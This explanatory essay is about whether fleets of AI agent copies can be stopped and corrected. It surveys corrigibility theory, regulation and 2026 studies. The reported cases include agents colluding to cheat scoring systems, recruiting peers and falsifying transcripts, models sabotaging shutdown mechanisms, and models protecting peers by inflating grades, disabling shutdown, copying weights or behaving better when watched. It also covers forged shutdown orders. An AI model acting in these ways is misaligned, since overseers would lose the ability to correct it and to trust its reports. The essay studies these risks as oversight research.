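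The article refers to the system and doesn't mention running copies, so one button for 1,000 copies would probably satisfy it. The requirement of a safe state may be harder to meet. If a purchasing copy stops after paying a supplier but before recording the payment, another copy may place the same order again. To stop safely, the copy might first have to record the payment or leave a note for whoever takes over.

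These duties don't apply yet. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them from August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

- December 2, 2027, for stand-alone high-risk systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services
- August 2, 2028, for high-risk systems built into products that EU safety law already regulates

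An agent that only buys office supplies would probably not count as high-risk, but one that screens job applicants could.

California's Senate Bill 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to promptly carry out a much broader stop, called a "full shutdown." This meant ending the training of a covered model and the operation of that model and every version derived from it, as far as the developer controlled them. The bill also told developers to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require narrower stops as well.

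The state's rules for driverless cars are more precise about partial stops. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes rules adopted in April that let the regulator limit a company's fleet size, its cars' speed, and the places and weather in which they operate. Local emergency officials can also declare an area off limits. The company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave, because a car that stopped there could block a fire engine.

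## Corrigibility when many copies run at once

Withdrawing copy 614's key works whether or not the copy cooperates, but it blocks only the means of access the engineer knows about. If the copy has an unrecorded helper, or another copy is ready to finish its job, the outcome also depends on how the copies respond when someone tries to stop one of them. This is a question of corrigibility, which researchers first formulated for a single agent.

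### One agent and one button

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, despite incentives to resist. An agent built to pursue almost any goal has such incentives, because it can usually achieve more of the goal by continuing to run. A corrigible agent has to do at least four things:

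- tolerate, and preferably assist, attempts to alter it or turn it off
- avoid manipulating or deceiving its programmers
- repair broken safety measures such as a shutdown button, or at least report them
- preserve the programmers' ability to correct or stop it, even as it modifies itself or builds new subsystems

Under the last condition, a corrigible agent may create new agents only if they are corrigible too. Nayebi (2026) calls this "corrigible progeny".

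Soares and colleagues modeled the problem in three steps. The agent acts, its programmers press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. It gets one score for ordinary work and another for shutting down on command. If the work earns 10 points and shutting down earns 2, the agent gains by preventing the programmers from pressing the button. If shutting down earns 20, it gains by alarming them into pressing it.

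A correction to the shutdown score can remove both incentives. It adjusts the score so that the agent expects the same total whether or not somebody presses the button. Unfortunately, it also removes any reason to build helpers that people can stop. Suppose the agent can write a helper with no stop switch, or spend slightly longer and include one. (The points are invented.)

| | Helper without a switch | Helper with a switch |
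|---|---|---|
| Score if nobody presses the button | 100 | 99 |
| Shutdown score if somebody does | −1,000 | 0 |
| Correction | +1,100 | +99 |
| Total if somebody presses the button | 100 | 99 |

The agent writes the helper without a switch because 100 is more than 99. The 1,000-point penalty makes no difference, since the correction cancels it. Soares and colleagues proved that the agent makes this choice no matter how small the gain or how large the loss of control.

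The correction can also lead an agent to press its own button. Suppose a coin toss gives the agent 10 points for heads and none for tails, so it expects 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button on tails, it expects 10, because the correction gives it as many points for a press as it would expect without a press, and the button goes unpressed only on heads.

In 2015, Soares and colleagues knew of no scoring rule that met all their requirements. The philosopher Elliott Thornley later restated the task as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause that, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

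### Why an agent might leave its switch alone

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, describes a robot that has a reason to let a human switch it off. The robot moves first. It can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait. If it waits, the human either switches it off or lets it go ahead.

Suppose the robot thinks an order has a 60% chance of being worth $100 to the human and a 40% chance of costing $200. Acting at once is worth −$20 on average, and switching off is worth nothing. Waiting is worth $60 on average, because the human will block a bad order.

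The argument depends on the robot being unsure whether the order is good. If it is certain, waiting for the human adds nothing. If the human also refuses one good order in ten by mistake, waiting is worth $90 and bypassing the human $100. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, extended the analysis to humans who reason imperfectly. They found that an AI system will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the human wants.

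### A thousand buttons

Each of these models has one agent and one switch. Soares and colleagues consider other agents only if the first agent builds them. The company started both copy 614 and copy 615, so copy 614 can fully meet the condition on progeny even if copy 615 interferes with a shutdown.

Suppose all 1,000 purchasing copies score a point for every request that the group fills, and each has its own button with the correction described above. The correction makes copy 614 indifferent to its own button, but it doesn't remove copy 615's incentive to keep copy 614 running. If somebody stops copy 614, the group fills 999 requests instead of 1,000, and nothing makes up the missing point in copy 615's score. Copy 615 therefore gains from preventing or reversing the stop if doing so lowers its score by less than a point, and the same is true of the other 998 copies.

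The designers could make copy 615 treat a press of any copy's button as a press of its own button. That removes the incentive, but all 1,000 copies then shut down whenever somebody stops one. The designers could instead give copy 615 a separate rule that, when another copy is stopped, it carries on with its own work and leaves the stopped copy's work alone. To follow this rule, copy 615 has to know whose button was pressed, which requires individual identities. Somebody also has to define which work belongs to the stopped copy. Soares and colleagues found shutdown hard to define even for one agent. An agent constructing a building might endanger people if it halted its machinery at once, but taking the building down could keep parts of the agent running for days.

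A simpler remedy is to score each copy only on its own requests, so that copy 615's score doesn't drop when copy 614 stops. But in July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together because they faced the same obstacle, even though each was supposed to complete its task alone.

### Another copy takes up the job

If the engineer shuts down copy 614 to stop a purchase, the purchasing software may well return the unfinished request to the queue. Copy 615 would then pick it up, read the same price list and order the same pallets. The purchase would go through without any copy disobeying, because the engineer stopped only the copy that was making it.

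The off-switch game suggests how copy 615 should respond. In the game, the human's decision to switch the robot off is evidence about what the human wants. If copy 615 is unsure whether staff want pallets, it should become more doubtful after somebody stops another copy for ordering them. But if the engineer stopped copy 614 only to move it to a different machine, the stop is not evidence against the order, and copy 615 should go ahead. Copy 615 can tell these cases apart only if the shutdown order gives a reason or specifies whether another copy may take over the job.

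In July, PHASEONE10841, which started the main message board, gave its research on cheating to a later agent with the same task, which Wijk and colleagues describe as its successor. Other agents set up automatic triggers that sent information about the scoring system to the board after the agents had submitted their work and stopped running. Shutting down either kind of agent would not have stopped its project.

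### Giving up a run for the group

Some agents also risked their own runs to help the others, in what Wijk and colleagues call "self-risking experiments". In one type, an agent tried to take down the program it was supposed to attack, to find out whether the package service would replace it with an easier version. If it didn't, the agent couldn't get the original back and would almost certainly fail its task. In several cases, agents crashed, broke or exited their own runs while giving the board useful information about how to cheat.

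This was partly organised. A leading coordinator often appointed a long-running agent as a "recruiter", which looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to take part. Some recruiters pushed hard. One argued that the other agent had already seen the answer in a forbidden way and so had no score left to lose.

That argument makes the behaviour less remarkable, since an agent that expects to fail gives up very little by ending its run early. The agents also weren't responding to a shutdown order, so the incident doesn't show how they would have reacted to one.

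It does show why an agent's willingness to end its own run is different from corrigibility of the group. The volunteers would do well on a test that only measured whether an agent tries to keep its own run going. But they gave up their runs to help the group defeat the scoring system, and many of the agents were also looking for ways to falsify their transcripts. A company might have stopped one of these agents without resistance and still made no progress in correcting the rest.

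Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* groups this kind of misbehaviour into three stages, from models that protect themselves to models that protect one another. The July agents suggest that models can protect one another without protecting themselves.

For a group of copies, corrigibility would have to cover what happens after one is stopped. The remaining copies should not restart the stopped copy or resume cancelled work. They should also report any helpers or queued orders they know about, much as Soares and colleagues say a corrigible agent should report a broken shutdown button.

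### An order that may not be genuine

A model receives a shutdown order as text, alongside web pages, files and messages from other agents. Suppose copy 614 reads "All purchasing agents must stop immediately" in a shared folder. The message could be from an engineer, another copy or a supplier planting hidden instructions. In July, agents developed conventions such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to manage shared equipment, but any agent could post under another's name.

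When a copy doubts that an order to pause is genuine, wrongly pausing usually costs less than wrongly continuing. In the earlier invented example, a four-hour pause costs $20 of one copy's work, while a faulty copy does $400 of harm. If engineers send such orders only to faulty copies, a copy should pause whenever it thinks there is more than a 5% chance that the order is genuine. But all the copies run on the same weights and will probably respond to the same forged message in the same way. Anyone who can write to the shared folder could then stop all 1,000 copies, which would waste $20,000 of work.

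A signed order fixes this. It would specify the run number, the required action and an expiry time, and the software around the model would check the signature. However, software that can verify the order can usually also end the run without persuading the model. Signed orders to the model itself are most useful when a safe stop requires its help, for instance to record a payment or list the helpers it has started.

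A shutdown order also has to reach the right copy. If the company restores a snapshot of copy 614 twice, both copies may remember being copy 614. The software should therefore give each copy its own number when it starts, and deliver the order through a channel that reaches only the intended copy.

None of this guarantees that the model will comply. In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) ran more than 100,000 trials in which 13 models worked on simple tasks while a mechanism could shut them down. Several models sometimes sabotaged the mechanism to finish the task. Some sabotaged it in up to 97% of trials even when explicitly told not to interfere.

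Models also obeyed the instruction less often when it appeared in the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions, than when it appeared in the user's message. A company would want the opposite, since the system prompt is normally harder for outsiders to tamper with. The models tested include GPT-5 and Grok 4, which newer models have since overtaken, so compliance rates may have changed.

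### What "you" refers to

An order such as "you must shut down" is clear when there is one agent, but with many copies, "you" has at least three possible meanings.

| Meaning of "you" | What has to stop | How copy 614 might get it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| This run | Copy 614 | It ends its own run when the order was meant for the whole fleet, and passes nothing on |
| The character, such as the company's purchasing agent | All 1,000 purchasing copies | It tells healthy copies to stop when the order was meant for it alone |
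| The weights | Every agent that uses the model, at any company | It accepts the end of its run because the weights survive, but resists retraining or deletion of the weights |

The third case makes it harder to test corrigibility by ending runs. A model that identified with its weights would lose nothing when a run ended, so its cooperation would be weak evidence of how it would respond to a larger correction.

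In the July transcripts, the later PHASEONE agent reasoned when choosing its name that it needed to distinguish itself from the first, according to Wijk and colleagues. Agents with the same task worked with their "exact duplicates" as teammates. These agents seem to have treated another run as a separate agent, even when the two had almost everything in common. They also cooperated with agents running on a different model, so agents did not need the same weights to join the group.

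This behaviour occurred in one unusual setting, and the same model could define its identity differently if its instructions described it differently. An operator can avoid much of the ambiguity by naming the run, agent type or model in shutdown orders instead of writing "you".

### Tests of whether models protect other models

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a 2026 study by Yujin Potter, Dawn Song and colleagues, tested whether a model would protect another model without being asked. The researchers put eight models to work at a fictional company. In each scenario, following the instructions would lead to the shutdown of another AI agent or the deletion of its weights.

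| The model's job | Protective behaviour that the researchers counted |
|---|---|
| Grade another agent whose results are too poor to keep it in service | Inflating the grade |
| Do the same with access to the shutdown settings | Switching off the shutdown mechanism |
| Grade the agent and carry out the shutdown, with or without monitoring | Complying more often when monitored |
| Move or delete files on a server that is about to close | Copying the agent's weights to another server |

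The model also received a history of how well it had cooperated with the other agent in a series of games. The history included a trust score for that agent of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10.

All eight models protected the peer to some extent even when their history with it was bad, and they protected it more when the history was good. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism for a trusted peer in 99.7% of trials, and that Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer's weights in up to 97%. Gemini 3 Pro also disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31% of trials on average with a peer, compared with 1% without one.

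Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly objected openly. It refused tasks that would lead to a peer's shutdown, called them unethical and argued that the peer deserved an appeal. An open refusal is much easier to deal with than a falsified grade, because the operator knows the job hasn't been done and can give it to someone else. It would still delay a shutdown if the company had relied on that model to carry it out.

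*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a later replication posted on the forum LessWrong, supports the main finding but not all the numbers. It covers five of the models, with 50 runs per condition according to its text and 100 according to an appendix. In most scenarios, protection again increased with trust. Rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, but Gemini 3 Flash's differed by more than 20. When the original team reran Gemini 3 Flash with the same set-up, its results had changed too. The 99.7% figure is therefore best read as a result for one version of a model at one time.

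The replication also replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low grade. The four models tested protected the human and the AI peer at rates that were not significantly different. This counts against the idea that models are especially loyal to other AI systems. They may be reluctant to harm any colleague, which would be easier to sympathise with but would still make them unreliable graders.

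Nobody knows the cause. Kahn lists possible explanations, including role-playing, imitation of training data and an overly broad idea of harm learned in safety training. The wording of prompts may also matter. Kahn describes Google DeepMind research in which models almost stopped scheming to protect themselves once the prompts no longer stressed the importance of the goal. Song told Kahn that her team's prompts contained no such language, but *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, a follow-up by the same team, shows that the standard prompt included an instruction not to end the session before completing the task and a statement that models needed no permission to complete it. The follow-up also includes a version of the prompt without that text.

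Training may also change the form of the behaviour without reducing it much. The replication compared three training stages of OLMo-3-7B, a small open model. The combined rate of the four behaviours hardly changed, from 16.3 to 17.5 and then 15.1. But copying of weights fell from 9.1 to 2.8, while the difference between monitored and unmonitored behaviour rose from 0.7 to 5.0. Results from one small model can't establish a general pattern, but a developer that tested only for copied weights would have overestimated its progress.

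These experiments are only partly about copies. By default, the peer was another agent from the same model family, and the prompt called the two "Agent 1" and "Agent 2", but they had separate histories and the peer had its own weights file. In the purchasing company, stopping copy 614 deletes no weights and the company can start a replacement within seconds, so models might object less to it. The follow-up also varied the peer's identity, using agents from other model families and an invented one, which is a good way to test whether resemblance matters.

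The purchasing company should be careful about letting one copy decide whether to stop another. If it uses a copy as a grader, it could remove the names and any shared history from the work. This would probably reduce the bias but not eliminate it, since even distrusted peers received some protection.

### What a developer's written rules can do

Anthropic trains its models to follow a written constitution. According to its January 2026 announcement of the current version, Claude should generally put safety first when its aims conflict, which means not undermining appropriate human oversight. The company reasons that current models may be mistaken or have flawed values without knowing it. This reasoning resembles the off-switch game, in which a robot lets people switch it off because it may be wrong about what they want.

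Kahn points to another passage, in which Anthropic tells Claude that it will try to preserve the weights of models it no longer sells, even if the company closes. Kahn suggests this might give Claude the idea that preventing deletion is important, although the constitution doesn't explicitly tell Claude to preserve copies of itself or other models. The passage could also have the opposite effect, because a model that expects somebody to keep its weights has less reason to rescue them and may find it easier to accept the end of a run.

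The experiments with Claude Haiku 4.5 can't settle this, partly because Anthropic released that model in October 2025, before it published the document. In any case, a general rule about oversight leaves open what the company's copy 615 should do about copy 614's unfinished order. An operator can specify that in the agent's instructions, for example by telling each copy not to resume work that somebody has cancelled.

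### Do individual names make a group easier to correct?

If each copy has its own identity, overseers can sign an order for copy 614 that copy 615 can recognise as meant for a different copy, and they can find out afterwards whether copy 615 resumed the work. Without individual identities, the rule "leave the stopped copy's work alone" has no clear meaning, and the only instruction that every copy can follow is an order for all of them to stop.

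Individual identities don't make a copy comply. The models that Schlatter and colleagues tested had the instruction and information about which mechanism it protected, but some disabled the mechanism anyway.

Names may also help copies work together against their overseers. An agent that can recognise another over several days can build up trust, assign it work and hold it to a promise. In the peer-preservation study, the agent whose history increased its protection had a name. Official keys could help copies even more, because a copy could prove its identity to the others. That would have helped the July agents, whose coordination suffered when one posted under another's name.

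But the July agents made their own names and keys, and Wijk and colleagues found that one coordinator sent hundreds of assignments to particular agents. Withholding official names might have slowed them a little. The shared storage where they could leave messages mattered much more, so a company worried about coordination should restrict that first.

The company can also keep most of the benefit of individual names without showing them to the agents. The order service must be able to identify which copy sent a request, but copy 614 doesn't need to see its own number. The separate program that holds its key can be set not to sign messages to other copies. An engineer can then send "stop and list your helpers" through that run's own channel, without including a name in the message.
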